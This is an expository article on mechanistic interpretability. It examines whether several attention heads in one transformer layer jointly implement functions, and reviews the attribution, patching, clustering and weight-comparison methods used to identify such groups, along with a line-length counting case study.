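# Groups of attention heads within a single transformer layer: the evidence for shared circuits and what it says about modularity

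## What would it mean for several heads in one layer to form a circuit?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It is built as a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much interpretability research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

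Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a network performs from its weights and internal activity. They have often treated the single attention head as the natural unit, looking at where it attends, testing what breaks without it, and giving it a name such as "previous-token head". Several lines of work now suggest that a few heads in one layer carry out some functions together. Whether such a group counts as a circuit depends on how heads in one layer can affect one another, which is largely determined by how attention is computed.

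### One attention head

Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers representing the token, and each attention layer and each MLP reads the vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel through which layers pass information to later layers, and which does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

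Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices, and with three of them it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ at each position. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

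Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The weights $A_{ij}$ make up the attention pattern, and position $i$ "attends to" position $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large. The head then averages the values using these weights and multiplies the average by its fourth matrix, $W_O$:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

The vector $o_i$ is the head's output, which goes into the residual stream at position $i$.

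The four matrices fall into two pairs. Queries and keys affect the result only through $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ matters. Elhage and colleagues call this the QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends. Values and outputs matter only through the product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves from the positions it attends to. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the keys leaves every attention score the same, as Li and Shen (2026) explain in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, although some ways of encoding position restrict which matrices work. The two products therefore have a definite meaning that single coordinates inside a head lack.

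The split between "where" and "what" also limits what a single head can do, as Elhage and colleagues found in models with one attention layer. For example, a head might help to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes the tokens "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit, on reading "keep", raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit raises both logits whichever token is attending, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Two heads could avoid this error if one attended from "in" and promoted "mind" while the other attended from "at" and promoted "bay".

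### A layer adds up its heads

Textbook descriptions have the layer stack the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and showed that the operation is the same as letting each head produce its own output and adding the outputs together. For a layer with $H$ heads,

$$x_i^{\text{after}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{(h)}$$

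Every head in this sum takes the same input, the residual stream before the attention layer, so no head can use the output of the others. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such constraints may require a head to compute something the model also computes at earlier positions, because the result at those positions only becomes available in a later layer.

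Heads in one layer can thus cooperate in only two ways. Their outputs can reinforce or cancel each other in the sum, or a later component can read both outputs and use them together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sketches the second way for a prompt made of example inputs and their labels. One head attends to the inputs most like the new one, another routes the corresponding labels, and a later layer combines the two. The sketch is schematic, but it correctly places the joining step outside the layer. Heads also need not cooperate at all. The residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while a head works in about a hundred, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact.

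All this assumes the standard design. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) notes that some architectures mix the heads' channels before the output matrix, so the layer no longer separates into independent terms.

### The usual meaning of "circuit"

In the best-known circuit, one head uses the output of another, so the circuit needs two layers. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some lines later, "Harry" again.

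1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Potter" attends one token back and writes into the stream at "Potter" a vector meaning, roughly, "the token before this one was Harry".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Harry" forms a query that matches this vector. Its keys contain what the previous-token head wrote, so it attends to "Potter".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies what it finds there and raises the logit of "Potter".

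Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. In Q-composition it enters the queries, and in V-composition it enters the values. Their induction heads worked even on repeated strings of random tokens, where ordinary language statistics could not help. A bug in their software made the model look simpler than it was. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, but the link to the previous-token head was still present. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) later described induction heads as a pattern that recurs across models.

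*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) defines a circuit as a group of heads that compose across layers, in which "the first head writes and the second reads". Read strictly, this definition rules out a circuit within one layer. Anyone who claims that such a circuit exists must mean something weaker: several heads whose summed output performs a function, without the heads passing information to one another.

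Even under the strict definition, we can ask about groups, because more than one head in a layer often has the same role. In GPT-2 small, Adler and colleagues list heads 3 and 5 of layer 2 (L2H3 and L2H5) as previous-token heads, L5H1 and L5H5 as induction heads, and L9H6 and L9H9 as "name movers", which copy a name from earlier in the text into the prediction. Larger models also have several heads with the same role in one layer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts 25 heads with the induction attention pattern in Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 24 layers, so at least one layer must have more than one of them. A shared label doesn't establish that two heads do the same thing, let alone that they do it jointly.

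### Three things a group of heads might be

Two kinds of intervention help distinguish the possibilities. Ablation replaces a head's output with zero, or with its average over a dataset, to see what changes. Patching replaces a head's output with the one it had on a different prompt, to see whether the model's behaviour shifts towards its behaviour on that prompt.

Heads in the same layer don't read one another's outputs, so ablating one leaves the outputs of the others unchanged. Any compensation must come from later components. For example, the "backup" name movers L10H6 and L10H10 can respond to the loss of L9H9, but L9H6 cannot because it is in the same layer.

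The heads in a group may divide the labour, each supplying a different part of the result. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives a very small example. The task is to finish sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small uses a chain of heads for this. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes part of the chain, in which the duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds the inhibition head 7.9, and inhibition heads steer mover heads such as 9.9 away from the repeated name. Adhikari reduced the task to six names in a fixed template, with 60 possible sequences, and trained tiny models without MLPs on it.

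A model with one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about one half, while a model with two heads in a single layer got every sequence right. If $R$ is the direction of the right name and $W$ that of the wrong one, the output of one head lay closest to $R + W$ and that of the other closest to $R - W$. These add up to $2R$, so the wrong name cancels out. When Adhikari gave the model two layers with one head each, it relied on composition, mainly through queries and keys. A model can therefore solve the same task by adding head outputs within a layer or by composing heads across layers, depending on its architecture.

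This picture is somewhat simpler than the measurements, since the contrastive head also wrote partly along $R$ and along $R + W$. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy shows what two heads can represent but is little evidence of how a large model generalises. Even in the idealised arithmetic, ablation can make one head of a genuine pair look dispensable. Removing the contrastive head leaves the two names tied, but removing the additive head leaves $R - W$, which still puts the right name ahead by the same margin as before.

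Heads are redundant when they do the same thing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how to recognise this: removing either of two redundant heads has little effect, but removing both has a large one. Suppose the right answer trails a wrong one by 2 logits without either head, and each head adds 3. The right answer then leads by 4 with both heads and by 1 with only one. Ablating one head changes no answers, so a researcher would have to measure logits, rather than count correct answers, to see the effect. Pairs such as L9H6 and L9H9 are candidates for redundancy, but a shared role name is only a reason to test them. Whether heads are redundant or divide the labour can also depend on the training setup. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without positional information, accuracy fell to about 70% and both heads learned similar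 attention patterns.

The remaining possibility is attention superposition, in which a layer implements more attention functions than it has heads by spreading them across heads. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that stands for some recognisable property of the text. If one head attends to the present token and another to the previous token, the layer can use each head alone for one feature and both together for a third. For example, if the present-token head writes "is a digit" with a plus sign and the previous-token head writes it with a minus sign, the sum is nonzero only where a number begins or has just ended. The two heads then implement three functions, and the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) record how much each feature relies on each head. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call each such list of weights a head-loading vector. They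 found that features with opposite signs on different heads were common in an 18-layer language model and suggested a comparison with edge detectors in vision, though they presented the work as preliminary. Toy models provide one possible explanation for why a layer would spread functions across heads in this way.

Under superposition, groups can share heads. Each head is polysemantic, meaning that it serves several unrelated functions, and ablating it damages all of them. A researcher who studies only one function will find what looks like a distinct group, even though some of its heads may also belong to groups that serve other functions.

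The layer's output does not by itself favour any of the three arrangements, because later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, an ICML 2026 paper, illustrates this with transformers trained on sequences whose ideal computation is known exactly. The task required independent updates for several hidden factors, but it constrained only the heads' combined contribution. Some heads specialised in one factor, some joined with others to handle a factor, and some worked across factors. The arrangement depended on the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

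### When a group would count as a module

To count as a module, a group of heads must meet three conditions. First, it must have its own function, which can be described without listing everything else the heads do. Second, its membership must be stable, so that researchers find the same heads across different prompts and methods. Third, it must be largely independent of the rest of the model, so that changes elsewhere mostly leave its function intact and removing it mostly leaves other functions intact.

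The last test is awkward for heads in one layer. People usually recognise a module in software or biology because it has more connections inside than outside, but heads in the same layer have no connections to each other. They get their input from earlier layers, and later layers use their output, so any unity the group has must come from a shared source of input or a shared later component that uses their outputs.

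Before we can say that a group's membership is stable, we need a way to decide whether two heads are "the same". Head numbers don't help, because the output of a layer is a sum, and Li and Shen observe that permuting the heads together with their weights "only reorders the summands". Heads 6 and 7 are therefore no more closely related than heads 1 and 12. *LEMON* (2026) adds that one can choose a different permutation in every layer, whereas the order of the layers is fixed, since each works on the output of the one before. To match heads between two separately trained models, Li and Shen therefore bring the two residual streams into a common coordinate system and then pair the heads whose QK and OV products are most alike.

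The division into heads is a real feature of the computation, even though a function may span several heads. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) considers a layer with two heads of four coordinates each. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight coordinates, 1,152 keep each head whole. The other 39,168 mix coordinates between the heads and in general alter the layer's function. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) fully characterises the symmetries of multi-head attention. They consist of reordering the heads and changing the internal basis of each, and both preserve each head's own QK and OV products.

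The one exception is that a head can be split linearly, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes. Two heads with identical attention patterns can divide one head's output between them in any proportion, $\alpha$ to one and $1-\alpha$ to the other, without changing the total. The question of which of two perfectly redundant heads produces that output therefore has no answer.

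Many recent models restrict the freedom to renumber heads. In grouped-query attention, each head keeps its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory while the model generates text. With $H$ query heads and $H_{kv}$ sets of keys and values, each set serves $H/H_{kv}$ heads. *More Value per Key* (2026) uses the fact that renumbering the shared keys and values, along with the blocks of query heads attached to them, leaves the attention module unchanged. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026), which shuffles heads to destroy malware hidden in a model's weights, proves that whole blocks can change places, and so can the heads within a block, but a head cannot move to another block by itself. A layer with eight query heads and two sets of keys and values therefore allows 1,152 orderings, while an ordinary eight-head layer allows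 40,320, by the same calculation as for the eight coordinates. The architecture fixes these blocks before training starts, whereas a head group is defined by function, and researchers could mistake one for the other when they interpret a measurement.

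## How does attribution pick out a group of heads?

Researchers usually identify a group of heads in two steps. The first is attribution, which divides the credit for a result, such as a token's logit or the value of a feature inside the model, among the heads. The second is deciding which heads belong together. Attribution is often simple arithmetic because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads. Grouping the heads depends much more on the researcher's choices.

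### Credit for a logit

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's output raises or lowers the logit of a token. The model computes the logit of token $t$ as the dot product of the final residual stream with a token-specific vector $u_t$. The stream is a sum that includes the output $o^{(h)}$ of each head $h$, so head $h$ contributes $u_t \cdot o^{(h)}$ to the logit. The model rescales the whole stream just before this step, and researchers treat the scaling factor as a constant for the prompt.

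A head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so the head's credit can be split further, among those tokens. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, split credit this way for prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. They called a head a "subject head" if it drew at least ten times as much credit from the subject ("The Colosseum") as from the relation ("is in the country of"), and a "relation head" if the ratio was reversed. They called the heads in between "mixed".

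Subject heads promoted facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, while relation heads promoted many countries, including Italy. A subject head and a relation head could therefore get equal credit for "Italy" while doing different jobs. Chughtai and colleagues could see the difference only by also computing the credit for wrong answers. However, the heads that divided this work were spread across layers, and the tenfold boundary was a convention.

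Direct logit attribution leaves out what later components do with a head's output. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six of the eight heads in layer 2 of a four-layer model wrote in the opposite direction to an earlier head, L0H2, and together erased about 90% of its output. When the researchers stopped these heads from reading L0H2's output, 91% of it remained in the residual stream after layer 2's attention, compared with 12% normally.

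Direct logit attribution nevertheless gave L0H2 large credits. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it credited L0H2 with raising the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". When Janiak and colleagues fed L0H2 unrelated text instead, the credit hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the answer. The six erasing heads plausibly form a group with a joint function, but logit credits alone would make them look like six heads that suppress the right answer.

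### Credit for a feature

Many functions inside a model have no single output token, so researchers also assign credit for features. They usually find these with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention layers of several models. For each layer, they took every head's weighted average of values, $z_h = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$, and joined these vectors end to end. Training on the joined vector instead of on each head separately allows a single feature to combine the outputs of several heads.

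The SAE computes the strength of feature $f$ by taking the dot product of the joined vector with a weight vector $w_f$, adding a bias $b_f$, and setting negative results to zero. Before that last operation, everything is linear. Cutting $w_f$ into one slice per head gives

$$\text{pre-activation of } f = b_f + \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_{f,h} \cdot z_h$$

Direct feature attribution credits head $h$ with $w_{f,h} \cdot z_h$. These credits add up exactly to the feature's value, apart from the bias, which belongs to no head. This still holds after negative values become zero, as long as the feature is active. As with logits, one can divide each head's credit further among the tokens it attends to.

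Kissane and colleagues also used a measure that needs no prompts. Each feature has a direction that the SAE uses to rebuild the joined vector, and this direction also has one slice per head. A head's share is the length of its slice divided by the sum of all the slices' lengths. They used these shares to find the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. But a length has no sign, so the "a number begins or has just ended" feature described earlier, with head weights (1, −1), would get shares of one half each, the same as a feature with weights (1, 1).

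SAEs also miss part of what a layer does. When Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept between 76% and 99% of the layer's benefit to prediction, depending on the layer. Feature credits cannot account for the rest. They also measure only how much each head contributes to a feature, so finding out how the feature affects the model's predictions takes a separate experiment.

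### Estimating the effect of patching

Patching measures a head's whole effect, including whatever later layers do with its output, but it takes one run of the model for every component. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. If $a$ is a head's output on the original prompt, $a'$ its output on the other prompt, and $M$ the quantity of interest, the estimated effect is

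$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Two forward runs give $a$ and $a'$, and one backward run gives the gradients for every component. $M$ can be something other than a logit. For example, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses attribution patching to find the heads that drive particular SAE features, and reports that head L13H1 recurs for features about one object being on top of another.

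The estimate is a linear extrapolation from the original prompt, so it can be badly wrong. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a tiny change in its query makes almost no difference and the gradient is close to zero, but the query from the other prompt might move the attention to a different token. Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after. A head can also look unimportant because its direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, so that a small error in either is larger than the difference between them. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time.

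They also recommend patching the top-ranked components directly, which catches heads that the estimate overrates. To check for heads with large effects that the estimate ranks too low to be tested, they suggest patching random subsets of the remaining components.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching estimates with real patching in five model families. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% of the range of true effects (number comparison in Gemma-2-2B) and 69% (factual recall in Pythia-410M). Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change. On the task of choosing the right name, head L4H11 of GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The reference circuit had 20 heads, so a researcher who took the top 20 would have missed it. A second-order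 correction moved the head up to 12th.

Even a perfect score for each head would leave out something that matters for groups. Suppose we patch heads $i$ and $j$ together, changing their outputs by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$. To second order, the effect is

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \Delta_i + \Delta_j + \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the separate effects and $H_{ij}$ contains the second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the two outputs. Zhang and Wang set the last term aside because it doesn't affect the ranking of single heads and would be expensive to compute for every pair. For a head group, though, this term is exactly what we want to know. If a later component needs both outputs, the term can be large. If the two effects simply add, it is zero. Ranking heads one by one cannot distinguish these cases, which is one reason why researchers also ablate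 heads jointly.

### Why the heads attended where they did

Direct logit and feature attribution take the attention pattern as given, so they show that a head copied something from an earlier token but not why the head attended to that token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". With attention frozen, attribution correctly traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain how the model found that token, which was the hard part of the task.

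Frozen attention appears as a fixed number in the formula Kamath and colleagues use to divide credit among heads. Suppose a feature with direction $v_s$ and strength $a_s$ at an earlier token influences a feature with direction $v_t$ and strength $a_t$ at a later token, one layer up. The contribution of head $h$ to this link is

$$a_s a_t \,\big(v_t^\top W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} v_s\big)\, A^{(h)}_{ts}$$

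They call this the head's loading on the link. These loadings describe one link on one prompt, unlike the entries of a head-loading vector. The formula covers a single layer because the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link passes through at most one attention layer.

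QK attribution explains the remaining factor, $A_{ts}^{(h)}$. The head computes this weight from a score, $x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_s$. If we write each residual stream vector as a sum of features, with strengths $a_m$ and directions $v_m$ at the later token and $a_n$ and $v_n$ at the earlier one, the score becomes

$$\text{score} = \sum_{m,n} a_m a_n \, v_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K v_n + \text{terms for biases and SAE error}$$

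up to a constant scaling factor. Each term in the sum is the credit of one pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the part of each term that the weights determine from the strengths $a_m$ and $a_n$, which vary with the prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the keys of the 3–10% of heads with high loadings, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". They had to intervene on this many heads partly because heads in later layers compensated. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

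Output attribution can miss a lot, as it does when a prompt asks whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if "red" replaces "yellow" in the prompt. Tracing either answer back led to fairly generic noun features on "banana", which didn't clearly explain why the answers differed. But the links ran through different heads. The combination of banana and yellow raised attention to "banana" in one set, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, while the combination of banana and red raised it in the other set, the discordance heads. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of both sets shifted attention accordingly and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

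In the same experiment, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to flip the answer, and scaling several strengthened the effect. This is consistent with the heads in each set being redundant, although Kamath and colleagues suggest that different concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement. A head that can flip the answer when amplified may still have only a small effect at its normal strength.

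QK attribution explains attention scores, but attention weights also depend on competition between tokens. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered its scores for the others, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find such cases. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position, which adds information that the residual stream doesn't contain. If the SAE misses part of the stream, the attribution for that part goes to an error term that has no interpretation.

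Researchers can avoid using an SAE. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split each attention score in GPT-2 small into 64 terms using the singular vectors of the QK matrix, which are perpendicular directions computed from the weights. Usually 20 or fewer terms mattered, and often only two or three. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds query and key features without an SAE.

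### Where to draw the line

Researchers need a rule for turning the credits into a group, however they compute them. The simplest rule is a threshold. In an invented example, a layer has four heads, A, B, C and D, which contribute 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and −0.8 to a feature. The total is 3.0, with the bias set to zero for now. Each head's share depends on how we treat D's negative contribution.

| How shares are computed | A | B | C | D | Group at 5% | Group at 20% |
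|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total, 3.0 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 10.0% | −26.7% | A, B, C | A, B |
| The same, ignoring the sign | 66.7% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% | A, B, C, D | A, B, D |
| Share of the positive terms, 3.8 | 52.6% | 39.5% | 7.9% | excluded | A, B, C | A, B |
| Share of all sizes added up, 4.6 | 43.5% | 32.6% | 6.5% | 17.4% | A, B, C, D | A, B |

A and B are always in the group. C is included at 5% but not at 20%, and whether D is included depends mostly on how its sign is treated. There is no general answer to whether D belongs. It may be doing something unrelated that happens to lower the feature, or it may suppress the feature on prompts where A and B would otherwise wrongly activate it, which would make D part of the function. Distinguishing the two would require looking at prompts where the feature should be off.

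Other published rules give different groups again. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that five attention components in late layers carry 80% of the absolute credit for one set of links. If we use 80% as the cut-off in our example and add heads in order of absolute credit, A and B reach only 76%, so we also include D. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. They apply this rule to parts of an attention score, but if we applied it to our four heads, it would discard C and D, which sum to −0.5, and keep A and B.

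*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) counts a head as active if its credit is more than two standard deviations above the mean. This rule favours small groups because at most a fifth of the heads can be that far above the mean, however the credits are distributed. Within a single layer of 12 heads, the rule could select at most two. If three heads shared the credit equally and the rest had none, it would select no heads at all.

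The shares also don't show whether the feature needs all the heads in its group. With a bias of zero, removing either A or B leaves the feature active, at 1.0 without A and 1.5 without B. With a bias of −2.5, the feature's value is 0.5 and removing either head turns it off, so it needs both. The heads' contributions and shares are identical in the two cases, so direct feature attribution can't show whether the heads are interchangeable, even though it is exact here.

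### Clustering heads by what they contribute

Applying a threshold to the heads' credit picks out a group for one feature or one prompt. To find heads that work together more generally, researchers can record each head's credit across many prompts or features. These values form the head's attribution profile, and researchers then cluster heads with similar profiles.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses a typical method for grouping heads, although its profiles describe attention rather than credit. The distance between two heads is one minus the correlation of their profiles. The algorithm starts with each head in its own group, repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their heads, and stops when that distance reaches 0.5. Heads in the same group can still be quite dissimilar. If head A has a correlation of 0.8 with B and 0.7 with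 C, C will join the group of A and B even if its correlation with B is only 0.35, because its average distance from the two is 0.475.

The number of clusters may simply be the researcher's choice. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) correlates the responses of 72 heads in an image model and shows the same heads divided into two clusters and into four. Neither number is wrong, but neither shows that the model has that many groups. Clustering algorithms return clusters even when the similarities arise by chance.

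A more serious difficulty is that although redundant heads have matching profiles, heads in a group that divide the labour may have quite different ones. In Adhikari's two-head model, the idealised profiles over the logits of the right and the wrong name are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. A method that measures similarity by the angle between profiles would therefore put these two heads in different groups, even though they solve the task together.

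Researchers can instead cluster heads by their connections. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links heads of GPT-2 that appear to communicate and divides 133 of them into communities with more internal links than chance would predict. The algorithm usually found five communities, which had 19 to 38 heads each in the partition shown. Because the algorithm is partly random, the partitions varied somewhat over ten runs. The first run's agreement with the others averaged 0.84 and was 0.67 at worst, on a scale where 1 means identical partitions and 0 means chance agreement.

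Some heads stayed together more consistently than the communities as a whole. The five induction heads were grouped together in every run, and so were the name movers L9H6 and L9H9. Since the two name movers are in the same layer, they can only have been grouped through their links to heads in other layers. But a community of 19 or more heads is larger than a layer of GPT-2, so these communities must span more than one layer.

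The choice of prompts matters for all activity-based methods. According to a description of HeadVis, a head visualisation tool on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, heads can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific dataset. Two heads with matching profiles on a hundred sentences about shopping might have little in common elsewhere. Even with a broad sample, a proposed group should be compared with other heads in its layer, because some resemblance within a layer is normal. In 2019, *What Does BERT Look At?* found that heads in the same layer of BERT, a Google language model, often had similar attention patterns.

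### Comparing the weights

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses heads' weights, which don't depend on the choice of prompts, to compare the parts of the residual stream that heads can read from or write to. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and each of a head's four weight matrices picks out a 64-dimensional subspace of it. For example, the columns of the output matrix span the subspace that the head can write to.

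The projection kernel measures how far two such subspaces overlap. Take the direction in one subspace and the direction in the other that have the smallest angle between them, $\theta_1$. Then repeat this with directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are 64 angles. The kernel is

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The kernel is 64 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If they share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10. Two random subspaces of this size have a kernel of about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a score that looks small can still be far above chance. Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution in making this comparison, because trained weights vary more than they would under this random model.

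Heads in one layer can be compared output with output or query with query, but comparing the output of one with the input of another makes little sense. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small in this way, including pairs in the same layer, and checked whether pairs with high overlap had the same known role, such as induction head or name mover. A pair with the same role had higher overlap than a pair without a shared role about 81% of the time. But pairs with the same role are very rare, and only 15 consist of two induction heads. The average precision was 0.047, which roughly means that only one in twenty of the pairs a researcher would check was a true match.

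The projection kernel did better than the other weight comparisons on both measures, and 0.047 is well above chance. It can suggest pairs worth testing, but most high-ranking pairs are not real groups when judged by these known roles. The roles are an imperfect standard because each head received only one, even though many have several, and all the roles come from the task of choosing the right name. Some apparent mismatches could be heads that work together on something else.

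High overlap is also ambiguous. Two heads that write to the same 64 dimensions may reinforce each other, cancel each other, or be active on entirely different texts. In models with grouped-query attention, heads that share keys and values automatically have maximum overlap in their key and value subspaces.

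## What does a well-understood head group do? The case of counting characters

Many of the texts that language models learn from, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. It is the most detailed account available of heads in one layer sharing a computation. It describes one group of heads that counts the characters in the current line and another that compares the count with the line width.

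The task is difficult for a language model because it receives tokens, which aren't labelled with their length. In the study's main example, the text has lines of at most 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves room for 8 more. The continuation "aluminum." needs 10, including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit. The model therefore needs the current character count, the width of the earlier lines and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

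Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### The count as a curve

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream separately for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, rather than a straight line. Six directions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. Mathematicians call such a curve a one-dimensional manifold, hence the study's title. A linear probe, a simple predictor trained on the model's activations, could still predict the count from the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect.

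The researchers also found ten features that each respond to one stretch of the curve. For example, one was active at counts of about 35 to 55 and another at about 45 to 65. The stretches get wider as the count grows.

A curve has an advantage over a straight line because its vectors can have similar lengths and still point in different directions. With 150 evenly spaced points on a line, either the vectors for large counts become very long or neighbouring counts lie so close together that noise blurs them. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, which makes differences in length harder to use. The count on the curve is still approximate, and probes that predicted one of the 150 values after layer 1 were typically off by about 5 characters.

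### Comparing the count with the line width

The second group of heads is easier to understand. The researchers found it by tracing which features led to the prediction of a line break in the "aluminum" example. Several links went back to the previous newline token. In the QK attribution, the most important key feature was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long", and the most important query feature was "the current character count is 35–50". So newline tokens store the width of the line they end, and a head can compare this width with the count at the current token.

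Gurnee and colleagues call a head that does this a boundary head. They trained probes for each line width and each count, and measured how closely the two sets of directions aligned. In the residual stream, the direction for a count of $i$ was most similar to the direction for a width of $i$, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. Multiplying the directions by a boundary head's query and key weights raised the similarity to almost 1 and shifted the best match for each count to a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such structure.

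A simplified version with a circle in place of the real curve shows how the weights can do this. Let the count $i$ be the point at angle $\omega i$ and the width $k$ the point at angle $\omega k$, and let the QK circuit turn the second point back by an angle $\omega\varepsilon$. The attention score is then

$$\text{score}(i,k) = \cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

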